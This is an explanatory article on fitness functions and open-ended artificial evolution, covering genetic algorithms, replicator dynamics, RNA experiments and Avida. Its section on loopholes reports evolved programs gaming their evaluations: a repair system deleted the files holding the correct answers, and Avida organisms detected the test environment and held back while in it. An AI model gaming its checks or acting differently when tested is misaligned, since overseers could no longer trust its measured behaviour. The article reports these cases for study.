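# Designing a universal fitness function for open-ended artificial evolution

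## What is a fitness function, and what would a universal one have to do?

Artificial evolution is the imitation of natural selection inside a computer. A program holds a population of candidates, which may be designs for an aircraft wing, simulated animals or other programs. It makes imperfect copies of some of them, deletes others, and repeats the cycle many times. Something has to decide which candidates leave copies. In most systems a designer settles this by writing a fitness function: a rule that gives each candidate a score, which decides its chance to reproduce. (Biologists use the word differently. Biological fitness is the expected number of offspring for an organism of a given type in its environment, and nobody writes that number down in advance.)

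Designers normally write a new fitness function for every problem, because a function that scores wing designs can't score timetables. A universal fitness function would apply the same rule to a scrap of self-copying code and to its distant descendants, even if they had become intelligent agents. Nobody has built a system that evolves from self-copying code to intelligent agents. Most of the people trying to build one work in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in order to study life, and they borrow many of their tools from evolutionary computation, which uses evolution to solve practical problems.

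### One genetic algorithm, step by step

The best-known of those tools is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland and his students developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. Holland wanted to study adaptation in nature, and engineers later used the method to search for good designs. The candidates are usually strings of ones and zeros. In each round, or generation, the program scores every string and selects parents, favoring high scores. It copies the parents in pairs, often swapping matching stretches between the two, which is called crossover, and mutates the copies by flipping an occasional bit.

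Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, works through a case small enough to follow by hand. There are four strings of eight bits, and a string's score is the number of ones in it. The random starting population looks like this:

| String | Score | Expected turns as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

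The scores add up to 12, so the average is 3. A string's expected number of turns as a parent is its score divided by 3. Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score. The program spins the wheel four times to get two pairs of parents.

Suppose the spins give B and D, then B and C. String A is not chosen, which is only slightly unlucky, because a string with a sixth of the wheel misses all four spins in nearly half of all rounds. B and D cross over after the first bit and produce 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not cross, so their offspring start as copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copied B. The second generation is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with scores of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The best string of the first generation is gone, but the average score has risen from 3 to 3.5.

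In the next round, the wheel might pair 10110000 with 01101110, with crossover after the fourth bit, and select 01101110 for both remaining parents. Without mutation, the third generation would be 10111110, 01100000 and two copies of 01101110. Their scores would be 6, 2, 5 and 5, for an average of 4.5. The population would again have a string with six ones, made from the first half of 10110000 and the second half of 01101110.

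If the loop runs long enough, it produces 11111111. This may take many generations, because none of the four starting strings has a one in the last position and crossover only swaps bits between matching positions, so the missing one has to come from mutation. At Mitchell's rate of one flip per thousand bits, that flip would take about 250 generations on average in a population of four. Real applications use populations of 50 to 1,000, in which chance hardly ever leaves every string without a one in the same position.

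### Genotype, phenotype and landscape

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, its inherited description, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from that description. The toy problem has essentially no phenotype, since the program scores the string itself. If the string encoded a neural network that steered a robot, the string would be the genotype and the robot's behaviour would be the phenotype, and a sensible designer would score the behaviour.

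In the early 1930s, the biologist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, which is still a common way to picture evolution. Each point is a possible genotype, similar genotypes are neighbours, and the height at each point is that genotype's fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill towards a peak. The population can get stuck on a local peak, where every small step leads down although higher ground exists elsewhere. The toy landscape has 256 points and no local peaks of this kind, because changing any zero to a one is always a step up, so the only peak is 11111111.

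Mitchell warns against taking the fitness landscape too literally in biology. An organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, so the landscape changes as the population evolves. For example, the best running speed for a gazelle depends partly on how fast cheetahs run.

### Selection without a score

Nature doesn't compute a fitness score, and *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) calls explicit fitness evaluation "the most biologically unrealistic aspect of GAs". *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) drew the distinction the field still uses between extrinsic adaptation, which has an explicitly specified goal, and intrinsic adaptation, which has none. Extrinsic adaptation goes with explicit selection, in which the simulator computes a score and uses it to select organisms. Intrinsic adaptation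 goes with implicit selection, which follows from which organisms survive and reproduce, without a score.

Their own model shows how the second kind works. Fifty simulated bugs start on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, and every second time step a lump of food lands on a random square. Each bug senses the food on its own square and the four adjacent ones, looks up its move in an inherited table of 1,024 entries, then moves and eats up to 50 units of the food there. It uses 10 units per step to stay alive and 10 more for each unit of distance it travels. A bug dies when its store falls to zero. When its store reaches 1,000, it has two offspring, whose tables carry random changes.

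Tables that lead bugs to food become more common because their owners live long enough to breed, even though nothing in the program ranks the bugs. Which tables work well also changes, because a bug can't find food that a neighbour has already eaten.

Bedau and Packard still chose the taxes, the breeding threshold and the rate at which food arrives, and they say that finding enough food is the only stress the bugs face. Implicit selection moves the designer's choices from the score into the physics of the simulated world. Whether the designer then imposes less on evolution than an explicit score would depends a good deal on that physics.

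The designer's role shrinks further if the candidates copy themselves. A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, with occasional heritable errors. A bit string in a genetic algorithm is a poor example because the simulator does all the copying. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started instead with an 80-instruction program that only wrote copies of itself into free memory. Ray argued that if organisms do not copy themselves, the simulator must contain the mechanism of selection as well as that of copying, and the organisms then "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

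The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s and 1950s what a replicator needs for its descendants to become more complicated than it is. Taylor (2001) describes the design in *Creativity in Evolution*. One part of the machine reads a description and builds whatever the description specifies. Another part copies the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the two in turn and joins the new machine to the copied description. If the description covers all three parts, the machine reproduces.

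Suppose the description also includes a fourth part that does something else. The offspring will have that part too, and if an error alters its description, they will inherit the altered part while the copying machinery still works. The description is the genotype and the machine is the phenotype. Because the copier can duplicate any description, however elaborate, the design itself does not limit what later generations can contain.

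### Four tests for a universal criterion

An evolving system can stop producing anything new even when it has room to grow. Researchers call evolution open-ended when it keeps producing new kinds of entities or abilities instead of settling down. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) call understanding it a "holy grail" of artificial life, but concede that the field has no agreed definition or measure of it. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), Lehman and colleagues in 2008 also linked the most ambitious problems in machine learning to the goal of reproducing open-ended evolution.

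Researchers tend to study either early life or higher intelligence, not both at once. A designer has to seed the simulated world with some ancestor, and *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) recommends matching it to the aim: a simple self-copying structure for studying early life, or a more complex creature, with some capacity for learning and communication already built in, for studying higher intelligence. The larger ambition is a single system that starts with simple replicators and evolves intelligent agents without any change to its rules.

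Any selection rule that could do this, whether a score or a condition of survival, would be a universal criterion. It would have to pass four tests. The bit-string example fails all four, though Mitchell built it for teaching.

Generality means that the rule applies to any entity. Counting ones does not meet this requirement, even though everything inside a computer is a string of bits. One could count the ones in a self-copying program or in a bug's table of moves, but the number would have no bearing on whether the program copies itself or the bug eats. Adami (1995) argues more generally that the strings of parameters in conventional adaptive systems have meaning only through the fitness function that interprets them, so the system can never learn anything outside the limits of that function.

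The rule must also be inexhaustible, meaning that nothing ever satisfies it fully. The toy score has a maximum of eight. Once the population consists of copies of 11111111, every mutation lowers the score, and selection removes the mutants. Taylor describes this as the usual course of evolution under an extrinsic fitness function, in which a population climbs to a peak the designer fixed beforehand and generally stays there.

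An easy repair is to let the strings grow and reward length. New adaptations then arrive for ever, since a longer string is always possible, but a string of a million ones can do nothing that a string of eight cannot. Taylor and colleagues use this case to show how easily a system can generate endless adaptation. It is the reason to ask that a criterion have direction, meaning that it favours new abilities over size or noise.

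The repair also breaks the rule against retuning, which forbids the designer to change anything along the way. Somebody had to notice that the population had stopped and decide to let the strings grow. Even without such a repair, a genetic algorithm has several settings to tune. Mitchell remarks that its success often depends greatly on details such as population size and the rates of crossover and mutation. There is no particular reason to expect settings that suit eight-bit strings to suit anything else.

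Any one of the tests is fairly easy to pass alone. A rule with almost no content, such as "whatever survives, survives", applies to everything indefinitely, but it doesn't ensure that anything interesting will survive. A rule that rewards a particular ability gives evolution a clear direction, but only until the population acquires that ability. Fixing one of these defects tends to make the other worse.

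### Why the criterion gets so much attention

Copying, crossover and mutation work the same way on any string of bits, whatever the string represents. Only the fitness function refers to the problem, so a designer has to write a new one for each problem. This is partly why it is the natural place to look for a fault when evolution stops.

Through the fitness function, the designer's imagination also limits what can evolve. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), a review of the method, observes that a fitness function may contain the experimenter's preconceptions about what a solution should look like, as well as loopholes that evolving programs can easily exploit. Ray goes further, objecting that creatures that evolve freely will find ways to exploit one another that no designer would have thought to reward, and that a selection rule fixed in advance shuts them out.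 *Biomaker CA* (2023), a project that simulates plant-like organisms, is based partly on the observation that a task can be too open-ended for any fitness function and still produce growing complexity.

*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes it as "a long-standing question" whether complex, open-ended dynamics can arise without a fitness score. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, gives a partial answer. Sharma phased out the external score in twelve runs of 10,000 generations each. In seven of them, useful genetic changes kept accumulating afterwards, but the complexity of the organisms levelled off. The system still chose survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, success at gathering resources and stability of interactions, so the removal was less complete than the description suggests.

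Sharma now suspects that the main difficulty is the fixed physics of the simulated world. Others also think it lies outside selection. Some point to the brittleness of computer code, which almost any mutation breaks, and others to the shape of the fitness landscape or the way a genotype represents an organism.

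## How does natural selection produce adaptation without a goal?

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Richard Lewontin (1978), in *Adaptation*, treats these three principles as necessary and sufficient for evolutionary change by natural selection. Without variation there is nothing to select. If traits were not inherited, a successful type could still leave many offspring, but they would resemble it no more than they resembled anyone else, so its success would vanish after one generation.

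The evolutionary biologist Lewontin points out that the three principles don't imply adaptation. They predict only that some types will become more common, and those types need not be good at anything besides leaving offspring. Adaptation comes from what Darwin called the struggle for existence, in which a variation that helps an individual survive competition or hard conditions tends to raise its number of offspring.

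In industrial areas of nineteenth-century England, air pollution killed the pale lichen on tree trunks. Birds could then spot pale peppered moths more easily than black ones, and the black form largely took over. In rural Wales, where lichen still covers the bark, the pale form is almost invisible and predominates. There was no description of a good moth in either place. Birds ate the moths they could see, so which colour did better depended on the state of the bark.

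### The replicator equation

If types copy themselves exactly, a single formula describes how their shares of the population change. The mathematician John Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives it from the assumption that each type grows at a rate equal to its fitness times its present numbers. It follows that

dp/dt = p × (f − m)

where p is the type's share of the population, f is its fitness and m is the average fitness of the whole population. This is the replicator equation. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the average and shrinks if it is below.

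Suppose a population contains 90 individuals of type A and 10 of type B. Each A leaves two copies of itself and dies, and each B leaves three and dies. Because generations don't overlap, a type's new share of the population is its old share times the number of copies each member leaves, divided by the population's average number of copies per individual.

| Generation | Type A | Type B | Share of B | Average copies per individual |
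|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10.0% | 2.10 |
| 1 | 180 | 30 | 14.3% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 360 | 90 | 20.0% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 720 | 270 | 27.3% | 2.27 |
| 4 | 1,440 | 810 | 36.0% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2,880 | 2,430 | 45.8% | 2.46 |
| 6 | 5,760 | 7,290 | 55.9% | 2.56 |
| 10 | 92,160 | 590,490 | 86.5% | 2.86 |

If the environment had room for only 100 individuals and the surplus died regardless of type, the shares would on average follow the same path.

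The expected turns as parents for Mitchell's bit strings came from the same kind of division, but there the program scored the strings first and copied them according to their scores. The twos and threes in this table are counts of the copies each type had already made, and nothing in the population uses them. The philosophers Matthen and Ariew, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, call fitness of this kind "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause".

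A type that becomes more numerous isn't necessarily better adapted either. Lewontin imagines 100 insects whose numbers are limited by food. In one scenario, a mutation doubles the number of eggs an insect lays but doesn't make it use food more efficiently. The mutants replace the old type, the number of adults stays at 100, and the only lasting effect is that twice as many young die before adulthood. In the other scenario, a mutation doubles how efficiently insects use food, and the adult population settles at 200.

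Lewontin sees no way to tell whether either new population is better adapted overall. Insects that lay more eggs are more likely to leave some survivors after a sudden change in temperature, but their crowded young are more vulnerable to epidemics and predators. The efficient insects cope better with temporary food shortages but suffer more from diseases and predators that attack dense groups of adults.

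### Is "survival of the fittest" a tautology?

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in the 1860s, and opponents of Darwin's theory have long called it empty. If the fittest are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the principle means only that those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have often invited this objection by defining fitness that way.

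Lewontin argues that an engineer can often predict which organisms will do better. For example, zebras that run faster and so escape predators more easily should leave more offspring, a prediction that could turn out to be false. Lewontin adds that such predictions are hard to make because lions may mostly catch old and injured zebras that would soon have died anyway, food may limit the herd more than lions do, and a longer leg bone may break more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the number of "design problems" an environment sets is probably uncountable, so there is no obvious way to add up how well an organism solves them.

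Most philosophers of biology have preferred to define fitness as a propensity, a probabilistic tendency to leave a certain number of offspring. An organism can be fit without ever reproducing, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Mitchell's string A, for instance, had an expected 0.67 turns as a parent but got none. On this definition, fitness explains reproduction as fragility explains breakage, and the principle is no longer trivial, because the fitter organism will probably, but not certainly, leave more offspring.

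It is difficult to find the right number for the propensity. The average number of offspring does not work, as an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon shows. Organisms of one type have two offspring every year. Those of another type have one in odd years and three in even years, which also averages two. If parents die after reproducing, one founder of the steady type has 1,024 living descendants after ten years, and one founder of the variable type has 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the steady type, which is the figure after nine years.) Because growth multiplies from year to year, a year with one offspring lowers the final number by a larger factor than a year with three raises it.

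One could subtract a correction for variance, but selection sometimes favours more variance, and the skew of the distribution can matter too. Brandon's own formula contains a term that has to be filled in case by case. The encyclopedia entry says this is because, under selection, any strategy for leaving more offspring prompts counter-strategies among competitors, so the list of relevant factors is probably endless.

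Pence and Ramsey proposed a more general definition of fitness in 2013. They defined it as the long-run growth rate of an individual's number of descendants, taken over every possible line of descent and weighted by probability. This rate is zero if every line is bound to die out, and it may not exist if numbers fluctuate wildly. Even when it exists, no simulator could use it as a score, because it depends on the probabilities of every possible future. Implicit selection avoids this problem by letting the organisms live and reproduce without scoring them.

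### Rock, paper, scissors

Type B always left three copies, whatever type A did. More often, a type's fitness depends on its neighbours, as with Mitchell's gazelles and cheetahs.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case in which nothing improves. Suppose a population has three types that meet at random. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The winner of each encounter gains one unit of fitness and the loser loses one. Adding the same amount to everyone's fitness, to keep the population from shrinking, would change nothing because only differences from the average matter. Half the population starts as rock.

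| Type | Share | Fitness | Change in share per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | −0.04 |

When rock is common, paper spreads because it beats rock. Once paper is common, scissors does better than average, and once scissors is common, rock does. The three fitnesses always add up to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant, so no type dies out and the cycle repeats forever. Average fitness stays at zero because every gain comes with an equal loss.

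In the rock-paper-scissors population, the variance in fitness is 0.04, but average fitness does not change. This conflicts with a common reading of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher announced in 1930. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Many readers took this to mean that average fitness rises whenever types differ in fitness and never falls. That holds for types A and B, where the variance is 0.09 at the start and the average rises by 0.09 divided by 2.10, or 0.043. (The division is needed only because the table has separate generations.)

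Baez explains the missing 0.04. Average fitness changes because types gain or lose shares and because the fitness of each type changes with its surroundings. The variance measures only the effect of the changing shares. In the example, that effect is +0.04 per unit of time, and the effect of the changing fitnesses, mostly the harm to rock as paper spreads, is exactly −0.04. George Price, Warren Ewens and Anthony Edwards argued that Fisher had meant only the effect of the shares. On this reading the theorem is mathematically correct, but Ewens concluded that it lacks the biological substance Fisher claimed for it. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) treats it as a postulate added to Darwin's theory, not as a theorem.

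Baez also proves a version that holds for any fitnesses that vary continuously with the populations. With a suitable measure of distance between populations, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the mix of types changes. So when types differ in fitness, the mix must change, but it doesn't necessarily improve.

Average fitness does keep rising in some cases. One is constant fitness, as with A and B. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) discusses another, in which both sides of an encounter always get the same benefit. In the paper's own example, three types of molecule help one another grow in a circle, with strengths of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Selection takes them to a stable mixture with an average fitness of about 0.098, although a different mixture would give 0.101. A population that started at the better mixture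 would move away from it, and its average fitness would fall.

If selection steadily improved the fit between organisms and their surroundings, groups that had already lasted a long time should be less likely to die out. Leigh Van Valen tested this using the fossil record of sea urchins, clams and their relatives and found that a group's risk of extinction did not depend on how long it had existed. Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that the environment keeps getting worse for organisms, so selection only keeps species from falling behind. Lewontin accepts that this may describe much of evolution but objects that it can't explain the colonization of land or air, where organisms found entirely new ways to live.

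### Does selection favour complexity?

Biologists usually measure complexity by counting an organism's parts or types of parts. Selection can easily reduce complexity, as an experiment from the 1960s showed, even though mammals have many parts and bacteria have few.

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They put its genetic material, a strand of RNA, into a test tube with RNA building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, where copying continued, and they repeated this 74 times. They timed the transfers to favour the molecules that finished first, and cut the interval in stages from 20 minutes to 5.

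RNA capable of producing infectious virus disappeared after the fourth transfer. By the seventy-fourth transfer, the molecule had lost 83% of its length. It took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original, and because each copy needed only 17% as much material, it produced new copies 15 times as fast.

In a test tube, the RNA no longer needed the virus's genes, which encoded a protein coat and part of the copying enzyme, because it had no use for a coat and the experimenters supplied the enzyme. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence by which the enzyme recognizes it, without which the enzyme could not have copied it. Self-copying computer programs can shrink for much the same reason. When Spiegelman's group repeated the experiment with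 a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying, the RNA acquired three small mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant.

RNA can evolve differently when it has to encode its own copying enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes an experiment in which such RNA was sealed in tiny droplets. Parasites appeared spontaneously when some molecules lost the enzyme's gene and relied on enzyme made from the others. The population diversified into several kinds of hosts and parasites instead of collapsing into one minimal molecule.

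The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) that organisms more complex than bacteria could have evolved without any push towards complexity. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, next to what Gould called a "left wall". Lineages close to the wall have little room to become simpler, so random changes occasionally produce something more complex.

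A simple model reproduces this effect. It starts with 64 lineages at complexity level 1, the minimum. At each step, every lineage has an even chance of moving up or down one level, except that those at level 1 stay there instead of moving down. After four steps, on average, 24 lineages are at level 1, 16 each at levels 2 and 3, and 4 each at levels 4 and 5. The maximum has risen from 1 to 5 and the average to about 2.2, although no step favoured complexity. Level 1 is still the most common, just as bacteria are, in Gould's view, still the dominant form of life.

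Gould also pointed out that life stayed almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its history, and that many parasites have prospered by becoming simpler. The proper test is to look at groups that started far enough above the minimum complexity for life to become either simpler or more complex. If selection favours complexity, these groups should gain parts more often than they lose them. The two studies Gould could cite, on the vertebrae of mammals and the seams in the shells of ammonites (extinct relatives of squid), found no such tendency.

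Later evidence gives less support to the passive explanation. *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (2008) reports a "probably driven" trend in many independent lineages of crabs, shrimps and their relatives. So many lineages would be unlikely to change in the same direction if complexity only varied at random. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* compared several statistical models of how the spine evolved in mammals and their extinct relatives, and ruled out both a random walk and a steady long-term rise. In the best-fitting models, complexity stayed near one level for a time and then shifted to another.

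A driven trend also need not come from selection. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* describes one theory in which harmless extra parts accumulate and other parts come to depend on them, so the organism can no longer lose them. Another theory attributes the trend to selection in ecosystems that favour specialization. Biologists disagree about which process matters most, and each may matter at a different scale. Gould's argument still shifts the burden of proof, because a rising maximum alone is not evidence that selection favours complexity.

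### The major transitions

Counting vertebrae may miss the most important increases. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 1995 that most of the growth in complexity came from a few major transitions in how organisms pass on genetic information. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, summarizes their list: molecules enclosed in compartments, genes joined into chromosomes, the division of labour between DNA and protein, cells with a nucleus, sex, bodies made of many cells, and colonies such as those of ants.

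In most of these, things that used to reproduce separately became parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that ended up inside other cells. Selection on the parts can still work against the whole. Cancer cells, for example, multiply faster than their neighbours until they kill the body they all depend on.

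Of these transitions, the origin of chromosomes is the most relevant to the test-tube result. Two joined genes take longer to copy than either one alone, so the joined pair should lose in Spiegelman's conditions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry argued that it can win inside a primitive cell that needs both genes and contains only a few molecules, presumably because a dividing cell might otherwise pass on one gene without the other. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* has since reported a similar result in the laboratory. Two separate RNA molecules, one encoding a copying enzyme and the other a metabolic enzyme, became linked after prolonged copying. Selection for copying favoured the longer molecule here because both genes helped it get copied.

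Turney concludes that variation, heredity and differing reproduction are enough for limited evolution but not for open-ended evolution. Turney adds that separate entities must be able to fuse and split, and that new mechanisms must keep arising to make the parts cooperate. Turney argues for these extra conditions on the grounds that all seven transitions are possible under them, but says they are not meant to make the transitions likely. A simulation could therefore satisfy every condition and never produce a transition.

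### How natural selection does on the four tests

Natural selection is the most general criterion available. The replicator equation applies to anything that makes copies, from moths to molecules. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, argues that selection does not even require copying. Adler simulated patterns that formed through random interactions and differed only in how long they lasted. The longer-lasting patterns accumulated and took part in more of the interactions that produced new patterns, so the population became concentrated in a few of them. When every pattern had the same lifetime, the population stayed much more varied.

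Natural selection also has no end point, because it depends only on how well organisms reproduce relative to one another. Lewontin notes that a thriving species can still go extinct when a variant appears that reproduces faster on the same resources. But endless selection does not guarantee novelty. The rock-paper-scissors population never settles, yet it never gains a fourth type.

In nature, selection has worked for more than three billion years without anyone retuning it. In two laboratory experiments, the selection criterion also stayed the same, but researchers had to keep adjusting the environment. Mills and colleagues kept shortening the intervals to keep up the pressure for speed. In the experiment with two cooperating RNAs, the researchers had to dilute the mixture much more heavily whenever the RNA became too concentrated, because otherwise parasites multiplied out of control.

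Natural selection has no inherent direction. It removed the genes from one RNA molecule and joined two genes together in another, depending only on what each molecule needed in order to be copied. Anyone who adopts selection alone as a universal criterion therefore has to get direction from the environment or add a goal by hand.

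## Why do hand-written fitness functions fail?

Most designers specify a goal by hand, which is enough for many engineering problems. Problems arise when they want evolution to continue for a long time or produce something complicated. Much of the best evidence comes from Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs introduced in Adami and Brown's *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (1994).

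Each program in Avida occupies one cell of a grid and copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. Its offspring goes into a nearby cell and replaces any program already there. Programs that run faster copy themselves sooner, and a program can get extra processor time by performing tasks that the experimenter rewards.

### Goals run out

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs for computing any of nine logic functions. Programs could read 32-bit strings, combine them and output the result. If all 32 bits were correct, the program's speed was multiplied by the factor in the table below. The only logical operation in the instruction set was NAND, so programs had to build every other function from NANDs. The factor was two raised to the power of the smallest number of NANDs needed to compute the function.

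| Function | Output bit is 1 if | NANDs needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first input is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first input is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
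| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions runs about 33.5 million times as fast as a program of the same length that performs none. Each function earns its reward only once in a program's lifetime.

In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common program at the end of the run back to its ancestor through 344 steps, each a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. From step 306 onwards, every program in the line performed all nine rewarded functions. A program could still gain by copying itself more efficiently, but not by evolving a new ability.

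Adami and Brown saw no fundamental limit to the complexity that this technique could produce, given enough time. They also pointed out that the experimenter entirely controls which tasks the programs learn, so in practice the length of the experimenter's task list limits complexity. Adding a tenth function to that list would count as retuning.

### Rising scores can lead the wrong way

Often the population never reaches the goal. One cause is deception, in which following a rising score leads away from the solution. David Goldberg introduced the term in 1987 for a narrower class of problems, in which combining good short stretches of a string does not produce the best string. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the broader meaning and compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but you have to push them together first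 to get free.

"Abandoning Objectives" (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Robots scored higher the closer they were to the goal when time ran out. Both mazes in the experiment had dead ends that run close to the goal. In the easier maze, all 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal. In the harder one, a population has to pass through areas with much lower scores before it can find the way, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4 runs, and novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up in new places, succeeded in 39.

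Most people would have written a fitness function that scores closeness to the goal. They could not have told from the formula that it would work in one maze and fail in the other.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, found a similar effect with images. Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed images, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions. Visitors pick the images they like, and the program mutates the networks behind them to make the next generation. Visitors can also continue from images that others have published. One line of images led to a skull in 74 generations, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

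Woolley and Stanley then made the skull a goal. They kept the same software, raised the population from 15 to 150 and replaced the visitors with a score for similarity to the skull. None of 20 runs came close in 30,000 generations. Only one of 20 runs recovered an image of an eye, and it took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 for a visitor. Runs aimed at two simpler images succeeded more than half the time, but with networks two to four times as large as the originals. Woolley and Stanley argue that the score rewards any small patch that improves the resemblance, so the network grows piece by piece and never acquires an overall structure such as symmetry.

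They also argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would make things worse. Doughnuts and dishes do not look like skulls, so a better measure would penalise them more heavily, even though they led to the skull.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the score because Woolley and Stanley chose a skull that somebody had already found. They acknowledge that a person who set out to breed one from scratch would almost certainly fail too. Picbreeder's visitors were good at finding some interesting image, which is much easier than finding a particular one. A universal criterion may need only that ability, though, since an open-ended system doesn't have to produce one specific creature.

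### Loopholes

A population can also raise its score without doing what the designer wanted. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected cases of this that researchers had mostly shared by word of mouth. They compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to optimise it.

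The best-known cases come from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in 1994. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small networks drove the joints. Bodies and networks evolved together in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Sims wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The early populations evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault that kept them moving longer. A tower picks up speed as it falls without any coordination, so it is much easier to evolve than working legs. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began, and a wide range of walkers and crawlers eventually evolved.

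Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before, but when Krcah watched them, he saw heavy heads on long poles, which kicked off, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.

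Fitness functions for software have loopholes too. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, because the test only checked that no numbers were out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

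Some loopholes are in the simulated world and have little to do with the score. Sims's simulator made small errors when body parts moved fast, and some swimming creatures exploited these errors to propel themselves by twitching. Implicit selection would not have prevented this, since twitching would help in any world where faster swimmers leave more offspring. William Punch used an energy formula from physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the formula, then ended the collaboration when the next result broke a different physical law.

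Charles Ofria, who had helped design Avida, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, without the complication of organisms that also became faster at copying themselves. So the system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because organisms had evolved that stopped copying whenever they received the inputs that the test environment always supplied. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms then evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by comparing each organism with its ancestors while it lived in the normal environment.

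Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often loopholes occur. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. The anecdotes also show how much the repairs depend on people. Krcah's numbers looked very good, and only someone watching the creatures could have known that they were misleading. A criterion that must run indefinitely without retuning would need to have no serious loopholes from the start.

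### Steps that earn nothing

Even an accurate score with no loopholes can fail if it rewards only the finished product. EQU was a good test of this. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it has 19 instructions, while the ancestor had 50 and could do nothing except copy itself. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, far too many for blind search. The researchers ran the experiment with different lists of rewards:

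| Functions rewarded | Runs | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

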